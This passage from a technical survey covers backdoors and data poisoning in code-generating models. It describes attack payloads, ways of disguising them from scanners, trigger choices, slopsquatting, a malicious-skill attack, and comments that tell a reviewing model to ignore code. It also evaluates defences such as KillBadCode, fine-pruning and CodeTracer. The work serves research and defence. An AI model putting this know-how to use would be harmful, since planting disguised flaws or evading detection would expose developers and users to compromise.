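CoProtector's crafted files make a repository larger and can confuse people, so it adds a warning against reading or running them to the README. The warning may disappear when someone copies the code into another dataset, and a researcher with permission to use that dataset could then unknowingly train on the poisoned files.

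CodeMark's changes are milder but can still affect how a program runs. One of them replaces a Java string such as `"yes"` with `new String("yes")`. This creates a separate object, so comparing strings with `==` can give a different result. DuCodeMark's line breaks change what a program prints, and its altered functions can return the wrong number. DuCodeMark calls its method harmless because models trained on the full dataset score almost as well as before, but that doesn't help someone who wants to use the code itself. FunPoison suggests giving authorised trainers a clean copy, which would also work for the other methods.

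Users of a watermarked model may also notice odd suggestions if the watermark activates unintentionally. PuzzleMark's broadest version, which can use any variable name as a trigger, did so in 0.8% of 1,000 Python requests and 0.1% of 1,000 Java requests.

### Using a watermark in a dispute

An owner needs only a model's answers to run these tests, so they may work on closed models. A few hundred queries would usually be cheap. DuCodeMark's mark was detectable at every level of randomness tested, which matters because an outsider may not control that setting.

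Commercial products are much harder to test than the models in these papers. The researchers trained or fine-tuned small models, with at most about 3 billion parameters, and queried them directly. In a commercial product, the marked code might enter during pretraining, and later training could weaken the backdoor. The product may also add hidden instructions to the prompt, filter the answers or switch models during the test. A negative result would therefore not show that the company had left the marked code out of its training data.

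A positive result wouldn't prove infringement either. The company might have had permission, or might have obtained the code from someone else's copy. DeCoMa also notes that someone who discovers a mark can plant it in other datasets. A model could then learn the mark without training on the owner's code. An owner could counter this by keeping dated records of the mark and of which functions carried it. But the owner would probably have to reveal the mark to prove the case, which would make it easy to remove from other copies.

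The CoProtector and CodeMark papers both present watermarks as evidence for copyright disputes. Neither describes a court or company relying on one, and both test their watermarks only on models that the researchers trained themselves.

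## What the planted code does and how it reaches shipped software

A payload has to give the attacker something useful and get past everyone who checks the code before release, whereas a watermark only has to be recognisable. The table compares the main kinds of payload that the attack papers describe.

| Payload | What a reviewer sees | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Weak encryption (ECB, a fixed key) | One word, or a key that looks random | Patterns in the encrypted data, or all of it |
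| Missing input checks (CWE-79, 22, 89) | Ordinary lines with a safeguard absent | Scripts in other visitors' browsers, files from the server or the contents of a database |
| Unsafe loading of data (CWE-502) | One call that works normally | Often, the ability to run code on the server |
| Disabled certificate checks (CWE-295) | One changed setting | Private traffic, if the attacker can intercept it |
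| Malicious package | A plausible name in an import or install line | Code running on the developer's machine, and perhaps in the product |
| Direct command | An unexplained download in the log | Immediate control of the developer's machine |
| Hidden register in a chip design | Two extra lines that don't affect the output | A possible leak from every chip made |

Missing input checks are probably the most useful of these flaws to an attacker in ordinary web software, because anyone who can open the site can try to exploit them. Disabled certificate checks are harder to exploit but attract little attention. *An LLM-Assisted Easy-to-Trigger Backdoor Attack on Code Completion Models* reports that 427 of 4,019 Python files using a common function for web requests already turned the certificate check off.

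A fixed key can help an attacker more than a weak encryption mode. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023), a study of how developers respond to bad suggestions, used a poisoned model that suggested a random-looking key that never changed. An attacker who knows the key in advance needs only the encrypted data to read what victims encrypt with it.

The hidden register is a payload for Verilog, a language that engineers use to describe chips. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a version that can be triggered by as little as the word "security" in a request. The payload copies the circuit's input into an extra register, with an instruction that stops the design software from deleting it. The circuit's output stays the same, so it passes the usual tests. Removing the register after release would mean manufacturing the chip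 again, whereas software can be patched. The attacker's gain is less certain, because someone still has to extract the leaked data from physical traces such as power use.

The CodeBreaker researchers sorted 247 vulnerabilities by how the scanner Semgrep detects them:

- **String matching** looks for a telltale name or piece of text, such as an outdated hash function or the address that opens a server to every network.
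- **Constant analysis** checks the value of a setting, such as a disabled certificate check or a key that is too short.
- **Dataflow analysis** follows a value through the program, as with path traversal or the direct call to Jinja2.

These groups are based on what a scanner has to do to detect a vulnerability, which can differ from what a person has to do. For example, a person can see the Jinja2 call on one line, but a scanner has to connect it to an import elsewhere in the file. The researchers worked out ways to evade the rules for all 247 vulnerabilities and tested five from each group, so none of the three kinds of rule seems hard to evade.

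### Do programmers accept the code?

Oh and colleagues first surveyed 238 people, mostly computer science students, although 83% had worked as paid programmers. About half said they always or often trusted code from completion tools, but only 12% said the same of tools that write code from a description. Only three participants gave security as a reason for distrust.

The researchers then recruited 30 professional developers, who had an average of ten years' experience, from three companies. Twelve worked mainly in cybersecurity. One group of ten had a poisoned completion tool, another had a poisoned tool that wrote code from a description, and the third had no AI tool. All the developers had to encrypt social security numbers, fetch student records from a database and look up the address of a website. The researchers didn't tell them that the tools were poisoned.

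The table shows how many developers in each group submitted code with each flaw, and how many of those took the flaw from the poisoned suggestion. One developer without a tool did not finish the encryption task.

| Flaw | Generation tool | From the suggestion | Completion tool | From the suggestion | No tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed key | 10 of 10 | 9 | 8 of 10 | 4 | 4 of 9 |
| ECB mode | 8 of 10 | 8 | 3 of 10 | 3 | 1 of 9 |
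| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 9 | 8 of 10 | 3 | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 7 of 10 | 7 | 5 of 10 | 3 | 2 of 10 |

The count of command-injection cases should probably be eight, not seven. One developer tried to make the suggestion safe by blocking two special characters, and the researchers counted the result as secure. But the program still passed the visitor's text to a command shell, where other characters can also start a second command.

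People with the generation tool usually asked for the code, skimmed it and checked that it worked. Those with the completion tool tended to search the web first and copy an example, which left fewer openings for the poisoned model's suggestions. Later suggestions could still make the code insecure. One security specialist chose CBC mode, which is safer than ECB, but then accepted the tool's suggestion of ECB while fixing an unrelated error.

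Security expertise didn't help much. None of the eight specialists with a poisoned tool used a secure key, and some said they were focusing on getting the program to work in the time available. They might have been more careful in a real job.

The study shows that developers accept poisoned suggestions, but not how much of the harm came from the poisoning. It had no group with a clean AI tool, which might also have suggested insecure code. In the SQL results, developers without a tool did just as badly as those with the generation tool, so the backdoor may not have caused all of the harm.

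CodeBreaker's user study was smaller but included a clean model. Ten programmers used the poisoned model to build a web page displaying product categories, then used the clean model to build a chat server. The poisoned suggestions contained disguised versions of both the Jinja2 flaw and a disabled certificate check. Nine people accepted at least one payload, and the tenth edited the code but left the payloads in.

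For their statistical test, the researchers counted 8 of 10 participants as accepting the poisoned model's code and 7 of 10 as accepting the clean model's. They did not explain why the first count had dropped from nine to eight. They found no significant difference, but with so few people, the test could have detected one only if acceptance of the poisoned code had fallen to 2 in 10. The stronger evidence is that nobody removed the payloads.

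### From review to release

The next chance to catch the flaw is code review, but a survey by Oh et al. suggests that many reviewers would miss it. The researchers showed participants two short pieces of code and asked which lines were vulnerable. 41% found the key-management flaw, 19% found the encryption flaw and 8% found both. Real reviewers have a harder job because nobody tells them that the code contains a flaw.

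Reviewers also have far more machine-written code to read. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, cite a 2026 survey of over 15,000 professional developers in which 68% used coding agents daily at work, and Google's statement that agents generate 75% of its new code. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) put the AI-generated share at Google at about 50% in early 2026, though the two figures may not count the same thing. Sun and colleagues say that developers review a declining share of agents' changes, but they give no figure. The share of code that ships unread matters more here than the share that AI writes, and it is much less well documented.

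Another model can do some of the reviewing. Sun and colleagues asked agents to check vulnerable code they had written themselves, and the agents identified the flaw in 70% of cases. Those agents had no known backdoor, so a company worried about a poisoned model would presumably want a different model to do the review.

Functional tests are little help against planted code that otherwise does its job. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote a 207-line Java class for importing archives, along with 33 checks of its own. The class passed all 14 of the researchers' functional tests but failed all four security tests, because it let an uploaded file choose which Java classes the program would create. This was an ordinary mistake by a model without a backdoor, but the same flaw, if planted, would have passed the same functional tests. Scanners look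 for security flaws directly, but even undisguised payloads often get past them, as Tran and colleagues found with CodeShield.

### How a flaw spreads after release

Once a flaw is in a project, clean agents can copy it. Sun and colleagues showed this in two experiments without backdoors.

In the simpler experiment, agents wrote 96 web applications in folders next to unrelated, finished applications. Compared with having no neighbouring applications, insecure ones lowered the share of new applications that both worked and were secure by an average of 3.4 percentage points, while secure ones raised it by 4.4 points.

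The effect was much larger when the agent needed the existing code. The researchers removed a section from real C and C++ projects at a place where a memory flaw had once occurred, and asked the agent to write it again. They varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. GPT-5.6 Sol avoided the flaw in 91% of attempts when the similar code was secure and in 42% when it was insecure. Across five models, the average gap was 35.4 percentage points.

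Common instructions can make the copying worse. For GLM 5.3, telling agents to follow the project's existing style doubled the harm from insecure neighbouring code, from 4.5 to 9 points. Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the copying in the C and C++ projects but didn't stop it.

A payload in a codebase could therefore spread without the trigger, and switching to a clean model would not stop it. A single planted flaw would probably spread less than these figures suggest. The C and C++ results come from 20 pairs of tasks in which the similar code was either all secure or all insecure, whereas a real project may contain one planted flaw among many secure examples. In the web experiment, five insecure examples nearby did more harm than one.

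Other projects can also inherit the flaw by including a library that contains it, even if their developers never used the backdoored model. After the library is fixed, each of those programs still has to adopt the new version. If the library's code is public, it may also enter the training data of later models, since the usual filters rarely check security.

### How often do clean models write insecure code?

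Estimates of how often clean models write vulnerable code vary widely, mainly because the tests measure different things. *Broken by Default* (2026) gave seven models 500 prompts each and found vulnerabilities in 55.8% of the outputs on average, ranging from 48.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 62.4% for GPT-4o. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study in which 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests. It also cites an analysis of 7,703 GitHub files attributed to AI tools, which found at least one detectable flaw in 12.1% of the Python files.

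Wu and colleagues tested newer agents on 450 tasks based on real vulnerabilities. The instructions described what the program should do and never mentioned security. Claude Fable 5 did best, writing code that worked and was secure on 25.1% of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 24.7%. Its code worked on 89.1% of tasks, so about 72% of its working solutions were vulnerable. Adding one sentence that asked for secure code raised its score to 46.2%.

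The 12.1% figure is probably closer to the rate in everyday files, though it excludes anything the scanner missed. The benchmark figures are closer to the rate in code where security mistakes are easy to make. An attacker would choose that kind of code for a payload, so the benchmarks are the fairer comparison for a backdoor.

### How much does a backdoor add?

One view is that a backdoor adds little, because code from models without one already has plenty of flaws for attackers to exploit. If 72% of working solutions to a set of tasks are vulnerable, a perfect backdoor can raise that share by only 28 percentage points. Clean models' mistakes are also fairly predictable. Security experts who examined 120 failed attempts for Wu and colleagues found that each model had its own pattern of failure. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, for instance, often reproduced the original vulnerable code from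 memory. An attacker can learn these patterns by using a popular model, without poisoning anything.

The opposing view is that a backdoor adds a lot of risk, because the attacker chooses the flaw and knows what to look for. Tran and colleagues' backdoor raised the rate of input-validation flaws in relevant real scripts from 3.4% to 90.9%. If every flaw that CodeQL reported were exploitable, an attacker would need to try about 29 of the original model's scripts to find one, but only one or two of the poisoned model's. The attacker can also disguise a planted flaw to survive scans that remove accidental ones.

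An attacker who poisons public data with a broad trigger knows the flaw but doesn't see which programmers accept the payload, so they still have to probe programs to find out which ones contain it. A targeted attack largely solves this problem because the attacker has already chosen the victim.

The two views apply to different attackers. Criminals who will take any victim can probably find enough accidental flaws, especially common ones like SQL injection. A backdoor is more useful to someone who wants to break into a particular well-defended organisation, or who needs a flaw that clean models rarely write.

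### Invented packages need no backdoor

An attacker can exploit even a model with no backdoor, because models sometimes tell programmers to install packages that don't exist. The attacker can ask a model many programming questions, collect the invented names and publish malware under one of them. If the model later gives the same name to someone else, that person's install command downloads the attacker's package, which can run code immediately. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation with the term "slopsquatting" for this attack.

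For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers to Python and JavaScript questions from five recent models. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of answers contained at least one such name. Of the invented names, 104 came from all five models, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. Churilov estimates that a survey of this size costs about $1,160.

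Attackers have made little use of these names so far. Only 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or about 1%, had a registered package within roughly six months, and at least one of those packages contained malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time. This had no detectable effect on registrations, but the comparison was too small to detect anything except a large increase. Registries also block some names. The models suggested at least 23 names that had previously been used for malicious packages, which may be more worrying.

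Checking that a package exists catches an invented name only until somebody registers it. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) tested models that run on a user's own computer and flagged 179 package suggestions as invented. About half of the names existed on PyPI, the main Python registry, and the paper describes them as squats or low-quality lookalikes. That probably overstates the danger, because the classifier judged packages by their metadata, such as their descriptions, and one of the names it flagged belongs to a Mozilla project. Another, `pil`, accounted for 36 of the flags and is easy to confuse with the real image library Pillow, whose import name is `PIL`.

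A backdoor would let the attacker choose the package name instead of waiting for the model to invent one, and could restrict the suggestion to one company's projects. An attacker can also steer the choice of package without changing the model's weights. *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) describes doing this with a malicious skill, an add-on that gives a coding agent instructions. Deleting the skill should end that attack, but any package the agent has already added to a project would remain until someone removed it.

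## Detecting, removing and tracing backdoors in code models

A backdoor in a model's weights is much harder to find and remove than a malicious skill, which takes only a moment to delete. Defenders can clean the training data, change how the model learns, repair the finished model, limit what it does in use, or trace a bad suggestion back to the poisoned data. The table lists what the main defences require and whether researchers tested them against an attacker who knew how they worked.

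| Defence | What it does | What the defender needs | Tested against an informed attacker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering, spectral signatures | Look for training files that a model represents unusually | The training data and a model trained on it; in Schuster and colleagues' tests, also samples of the poison | Not in those tests, though AFRAIDOOR later evaded spectral signatures |
| KillBadCode | Deletes training files that contain out-of-place words | The training data and about 2,000 clean snippets | Yes, two attacks |
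| Deceptive cross-entropy | Limits the pull of surprising training examples | Control of the training | The paper discusses such attacks |
| Fine-pruning | Removes idle parts of the model, then retrains it | The weights and some clean, representative code | No |
| Trigger inversion | Searches for text that forces a wrong answer | The weights, clean examples and a list of possible wrong answers | No, the 2026 tests used clean models |
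| Semantic Consensus Decoding | Plays down inessential words in a request | Control of how the model picks each token, plus a small second model | Discussed but not run |
| CodeTracer | Finds the training files behind a bad suggestion | The training files and an honest report of the suggestion | Yes, two attacks |

### Unusual files in the training data

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both assume that poisoned files leave a mark in the internal values of a model trained on them. Activation clustering works as follows:

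1. The defender runs each file through the trained model and records the values in its last layer.
2. A statistical method compresses each record to ten numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm splits the files into two groups with similar records.
4. The defender treats one group as poisoned and deletes it.

The spectral signatures method starts from the same records. The defender subtracts the average record from each one and finds the direction in which the results vary most. The defender then scores each file by how far it lies along that direction and deletes those that score above a threshold.

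Schuster and colleagues gave both methods a big advantage by calibrating them on the attacker's files. The table shows the share of clean files each method wrongly flagged and the share of poisoned files it found.

| Completer, attack and insecure option | Clustering, clean flagged | Clustering, poison found | Spectral, clean flagged | Spectral, poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, everyone, ECB | 81.0% | 86.0% | 83.2% | 80.0% |
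| GPT-2, everyone, SSLv3 | 45.0% | 75.0% | 48.8% | 43.0% |
| GPT-2, targeted, ECB | 41.2% | 92.3% | 89.8% | 82.7% |
| GPT-2, targeted, SSLv3 | 42.9% | 73.0% | 57.2% | 57.0% |
| Pythia, everyone, ECB | 87.5% | 100.0% | 54.8% | 39.0% |
| Pythia, everyone, SSLv3 | 33.6% | 100.0% | 20.5% | 98.0% |
| Pythia, targeted, ECB | 54.9% | 100.0% | 50.1% | 42.3% |
| Pythia, targeted, SSLv3 | 44.5% | 99.7% | 17.8% | 100.0% |

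Clustering flagged at least a third of the clean files in every test. Spectral signatures worked reasonably well on Pythia's SSLv3 backdoors, but in the other six tests they flagged a larger share of the clean files than of the poisoned ones, which is slightly worse than deleting files at random. This is probably because these poisoned files are ordinary programs with a few changed lines, so they don't stand out as a group.

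Even a false positive rate of 20% is too high for a large corpus. Suppose a million files include 250 poisoned ones, and a filter finds all 250 but also flags 20% of the clean files. That adds 199,950 clean files, so only about one flagged file in 800 is poisoned. At a minute per file, checking every flagged file would take one person about 3,300 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work.

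The developer could instead delete all the flagged files, which make up a fifth of the corpus. A model might still work without them, as models did after DeCoMa's larger cuts. But the filter would also flag 200,000 files in a corpus with no poison, so the developer couldn't use it to determine whether anyone had attacked. A language model could review the flagged files cheaply, but the one Gao and colleagues tested missed most of the poison.

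Simpler checks, such as filtering by repository size or by similarity to the target's code, also have problems. The data poisoning attack of Schuster and colleagues adds at least 800 files, with about 180,000 lines in total, and only 1.5% of repositories are that large. But those repositories supply about 42% of the lines in the training corpus, so a developer can't simply exclude them, and an attacker can also spread the files over several repositories. Comparing the poisoned files with the target's own code didn't help either, because a plagiarism detector matched 42 lines on average between the target's files and the attacker's, but 46 between the target's files and randomly chosen ones.

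A company worried about its own code could search the corpus for the identifying features an attacker would use. Schuster and colleagues expect this to work well, but each search protects only one target.

### Words that look out of place

KillBadCode, which Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, introduced, looks for the trigger itself. It uses a very simple language model that predicts each token from the three before it, trained on a small amount of clean code. The tool deletes one token at a time from each snippet and checks whether the rest becomes more predictable. If *H*(*s*) is the model's average surprise at snippet *s*, each token *t* gets the score

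Σ<sub>s</sub> max(0, *H*(*s*) − *H*(*s* without *t*)).

The tool treats the ten tokens with the highest total scores as triggers and deletes every snippet that contains one. It adds up each token's scores across snippets because a trigger looks odd repeatedly, even if an ordinary word looks odder in any one snippet. A simple model works better here than a powerful one. When CodeLlama replaced the simple model, the tool flagged 93% of the clean code in one test, probably because a large model can use the wider context to predict an odd word.

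Sun and colleagues tested the tool on four tasks and five kinds of trigger, made of dead code or changed names, with 1% of the data poisoned. They report that it found every poisoned sample in all 20 tests, with an average false positive rate of 8.30%, although the rates in their main table average just under 7%. The highest rate was 23%, for triggers that renamed variables in defect detection.

Two of the other figures are doubtful. The paper gives a precision (the share of flagged snippets that are really poisoned) of 96% for one defect-detection test. But in that test the tool flagged about 820 clean functions (3.81% of about 21,600) and roughly 220 poisoned ones, which makes the precision about 21%. In one code-repair test, a model trained on the cleaned data still wrote the attacker's program 15% of the time. An unpoisoned model never did, so the cleaned data probably still contained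 some poison.

KillBadCode remained fairly effective against attackers who knew about it. It found 96% of the poisoned code when the attack blended the trigger with words that suited the context, and 95% when the attack put the trigger wherever it looked most natural. The researchers also tried the common word "get" as a trigger, which doesn't look odd, but the resulting backdoor was weak because so much clean code contains the word.

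The defence is less promising for code completion. It isn't designed for triggers in comments, and triggers such as a Flask import or a project's module name look natural. The tests also never used less than 1% poisoned data. With 250 poisoned files in a million, the trigger's total would be 40 times smaller relative to everything else than at 1%, and ordinary words could easily fill the top ten. Results also depend heavily on the tokeniser, which splits code into tokens. With CodeBERT's tokeniser, the defence found only 8% of the poison in defect detection.

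### A loss that trusts surprises less

A developer who can't find the poisoned examples may still be able to make the model learn less from them. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) observe that models learn the main patterns in their data first and pick up backdoors later. They attribute the later backdoor learning to cross-entropy, the usual training loss. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, the loss is −log *p* and its slope is −1/*p*, so the less the model expects a token, the more strongly that example affects training, with no upper limit.

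Their replacement mixes the model's prediction with the training answer before calculating the loss:

*p*′ = α<sup>epoch</sup> *p* + (1 − α<sup>epoch</sup>) *y*′.

Here *y*′ is a slightly softened version of the training answer, α is a number below 1, and the epoch is the number of passes over the data. For a token to which the model assigns almost zero probability, the pull is at most about α<sup>epoch</sup>/(1 − α<sup>epoch</sup>), which shrinks with every pass.

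In the basicRAT case, GPT-2 assigned CBC about 24 times the probability of ECB before the attack. Under ordinary cross-entropy, a training file that uses ECB therefore affects the model about 24 times as strongly as one that uses CBC. With α set to 0.9 for illustration, that ratio falls to about 7 on the first pass and 1.5 on the tenth, so the many clean examples can more easily outweigh the few poisoned ones.

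In tests on five models with 125 to 350 million parameters, attackers put an odd word in requests for code or an odd function name in code to be repaired. Before the defence, the attacks' average success rate was between 36% and 98%, depending on the model. With the new loss function, it was zero for every model and dataset. Similarity to the reference code changed little on average, though CodeT5's BLEU score (out of 100) fell from 74.7 to 71.7 on one Python dataset.

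The payloads were an obvious SQL injection and an infinite loop, which clean examples strongly contradict. The defence may also be less effective in pretraining, where a model often trains on each file only once or a few times, so α<sup>epoch</sup> has little time to fall. A loss that gives less weight to surprising data could also slow the learning of rare but legitimate code.

### Repairing a finished model

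Fine-pruning is meant to remove a backdoor after training, on the assumption that the backdoor depends on parts of the network that do little on clean input. Schuster and colleagues removed the least active 80% of units in GPT-2's last layer, then retrained the model on clean code. They did the same to Pythia. The table shows how often the insecure option was the top suggestion in the target's files.

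| Completer and insecure option | Model poisoning, before | After | Data poisoning, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 73.6% | 0.0% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 69.6% | 3.3% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, ECB | 27.3% | 6.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 58.2% | 33.7% | 96.7% | 33.3% |

Fine-pruning almost entirely removed the attack's effect from GPT-2, but Pythia still suggested SSLv3 a third of the time. It also reduced top-five accuracy by 1 to 2.5 percentage points for GPT-2 and by 4 to 7 for Pythia, more than the attacks had. Without separate evidence that a model was poisoned, a developer would have to fine-prune every model and accept this loss of accuracy even on clean ones.

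### Searching for unknown triggers

EliBadCode uses trigger inversion, a search meant to show whether a trained model is poisoned. For each possible wrong answer *y*, the defender searches for the text *t* that, when added to clean inputs, minimises the model's average loss for the answer *y*. If one answer is much easier to force than the others, the model may have a backdoor, and the *t* found for that answer approximates its trigger.

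This works much better for a defect detector, which has only two possible answers, than for a model that writes code, where the defender must guess which of countless payloads the attacker chose before starting the search.

False alarms are the other difficulty, because the search also turns up natural triggers. Chen and colleagues built an improved scanner, ScanNBT, to find more of these triggers. After ten steps in a row without improvement, it saves the best trigger so far, bans that trigger's tokens and starts again elsewhere. On a CodeBERT defect detector, the older EliBadCode kept finding variations on the same words, while ScanNBT found far more varied triggers of similar strength in the same 15 minutes. Searches on summarising and repair models took roughly four to six hours for each wrong answer.

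Once a scanner has found a trigger, the developer can train the model to give correct answers when the trigger is present. This unlearning cut the success rate of natural triggers from 68% to 1% for UniXcoder and from 38% to 2% for CodeBERT. Accuracy in defect detection did not fall, but ranking quality in code search dropped by 2.5 to 4.6 points on a 100-point scale. Unlearning removes only the triggers the scanner found, and the tests don't show how many others remained. KillBadCode and the deceptive loss gave inconsistent results on natural triggers. The deceptive loss raised the success rate for CodeBERT from 38% to 47%, perhaps because the training data contained no poison for it to counteract.

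Yan and colleagues' scanner needs no trigger, since it checks a model's output for one named flaw. But a buyer who doesn't know which flaw to look for has to check for many, which makes the scanner's 11% false alarm rate a problem. If the errors were independent, checking a clean model for 15 flaws would produce at least one false alarm 83% of the time. Scanning a hub for malicious chat templates, as malspark did, is much easier because people can read a template's text, but they can't read a backdoor in a model's weights the same way.

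### Using a model that may be poisoned

Semantic Consensus Decoding, which Yang and colleagues designed in 2026 for models that write Verilog, tries to weaken a trigger without finding it. It relies on a guess about attackers: that they hide triggers in words that don't affect what the circuit does, such as "security" in a request for a "security 8-bit counter". A small model with 0.6 billion parameters strips the request down to its functional requirements. The main model then scores every possible next token twice, once for the full request and once for the short one, and the software combines the scores:

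score = short + *e*<sup>−β*D*</sup> × (full − short).

*D* measures how much the two sets of scores differ. If they are nearly the same, the full request determines the output. At the default β of 1.5, a *D* of 2 leaves the extra words with 5% of their influence.

The researchers poisoned three models with 7 billion parameters, using a rare word, a harmless-looking sentence or the word "security" as the trigger. These are the average attack success rates on two Verilog benchmarks:

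| Defence | VerilogEval | ResBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.2% | 92.9% |
| Deleting the five oddest words | 60.3% | 11.9% |
| Translating into Chinese and back | 68.6% | 48.0% |
| Rewording by GPT-5 | 23.9% | 13.3% |
| Semantic Consensus Decoding | 2.2% | 2.6% |

The paper's headline figure for ResBench is 1.4%, but for one model that figure uses a stronger setting than the default. Rewording failed about half the time on VerilogEval when the trigger was "security", because GPT-5 replaced it with words like "secure" that also set off the backdoor.

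Yang and colleagues report that the defence preserves or improves the quality of the code. The largest gain, for CodeLlama, is questionable because the percentages behind it fit totals of 132 or 84 tasks instead of the benchmark's 156. The average may have risen because some tasks were missing. The scores also come from requests that contain a trigger, so they don't show how the defence affects code written for ordinary requests.

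The paper's proof that no trigger can push a token's score by more than 1/(β*e*), about 0.25 at the default setting, assumes that *D* is about as large as the push. *D* is an average over the whole vocabulary, so it can be much smaller. If a trigger raised one token's score by 10 and left the other 31,999 unchanged, *D* would be only 0.056, and 92% of the push would get through. The measured results suggest that today's backdoors change many scores at once, but an attacker who controls the training could try to change only a few.

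An attacker could also put the trigger in a functional requirement, such as special handling for one input value. The researchers' only complete defense is to ignore the request and use just the circuit's list of inputs and outputs. On one model, this stopped every attack but cut the share of working designs from 46% to 17%. The method also doesn't transfer easily to code completion, because a Flask import is both the trigger and something the program needs.

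Anyone can scan a model's output, because scanning requires no access to the model itself. But the scanner has to be able to detect the flaw, and attackers can rewrite payloads until scanners no longer flag them.

Users of coding agents can limit the damage a backdoor does without detecting it. An agent in a sandbox without internet access can't download the attacker's script, forward the user's commands or give the attacker remote access. It can still delete the project, so it should work on a copy. Many jobs need the internet, for example to install packages. Users can restrict the agent to a list of approved sites, but if the list includes a public package registry, the agent could still install a malicious package. None of these limits stops an agent from writing vulnerable code, which leaves the sandbox when the developer accepts it.

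### Tracing a bad suggestion to its source

If the other defences fail and somebody notices a planted flaw, the developer will want to know which training files caused it. CodeTracer, published by Gao and colleagues in July 2026, does this in three steps:

1. GPT-4.1 reads the prompt and the bad suggestion and writes a "fingerprint", which describes the flaw, its plain form and ways of disguising it.
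2. A smaller model turns the bad code and every function in the training files into vectors. Each file's score is that of its most similar function, and the 500 highest-scoring files go forward.
3. GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

The main tests used 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 with TrojanPuzzle's extra copies. The table gives the results for the Flask flaw. Poison Forensics, an earlier tracing method, groups the files by their influence on the model and discards groups unconnected to the bad output.

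| Attack | Poison missed by CodeTracer | Clean files flagged by CodeTracer | Poison missed by Poison Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1% | 40 | 63% |
| COVERT | 1% | 26 | 61% |
| TrojanPuzzle | 3% | 52 | 68% |
| CodeBreaker, disguised from analysers | 1% | 32 | 38% |
| CodeBreaker, disguised from GPT-4 | 1% | 36 | 17% |
| CodeBreaker, disguised from ChatGPT | 0% | 47 | 42% |
| BADCODE | 1% | 51 | 59% |
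| CodePoisoner | 3% | 43 | 60% |

Results for disabled certificate checks and open servers were similar. Across the three flaws, the ten other tracing methods missed between 17% and 100% of the poison. Most of them were designed for different problems, such as finding a false document among search results, so the comparison somewhat overstates CodeTracer's advantage. Removing the files CodeTracer identified cut the attacks' success rates from 17–89% to at most 3%. Each trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

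CodeTracer's false positive rate is at most 0.09%, but poisoned files are so rare that most of the files it flags are clean. In the plain Flask attack, it flagged 40 clean files and about 20 poisoned ones. Many of the 40 probably contain the same insecure call by honest mistake, since the tool detects the flaw, not the intent behind it. Deleting these clean files does no harm and may make the model safer, but accusing a flagged file's author of poisoning would be wrong about two times out of three.

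The researchers also attacked the tool. Padding the malicious function with unrelated code, to make it look less like the bad suggestion, raised the share of poison missed from 2% to 5%. Adding comments with instructions for the reviewing model to ignore the nearby code didn't change the share. The tool is limited more by its list of 500 files, because it can't identify more poisoned files than it examines. A longer list raises that limit but requires more review. In the Flask tests, the tool missed no more than 4% of the poison with lists of up to 5,000 files.

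CodeTracer can't help the user of a downloaded model whose training files are unavailable. It also assumes that the poison entered during fine-tuning and that the original model was clean. It can't start until someone recognises a bad suggestion, which the programmers in the CodeBreaker user study failed to do. An attacker could also file a false report to get harmless files removed, so Gao and colleagues recommend that a person check each report first.
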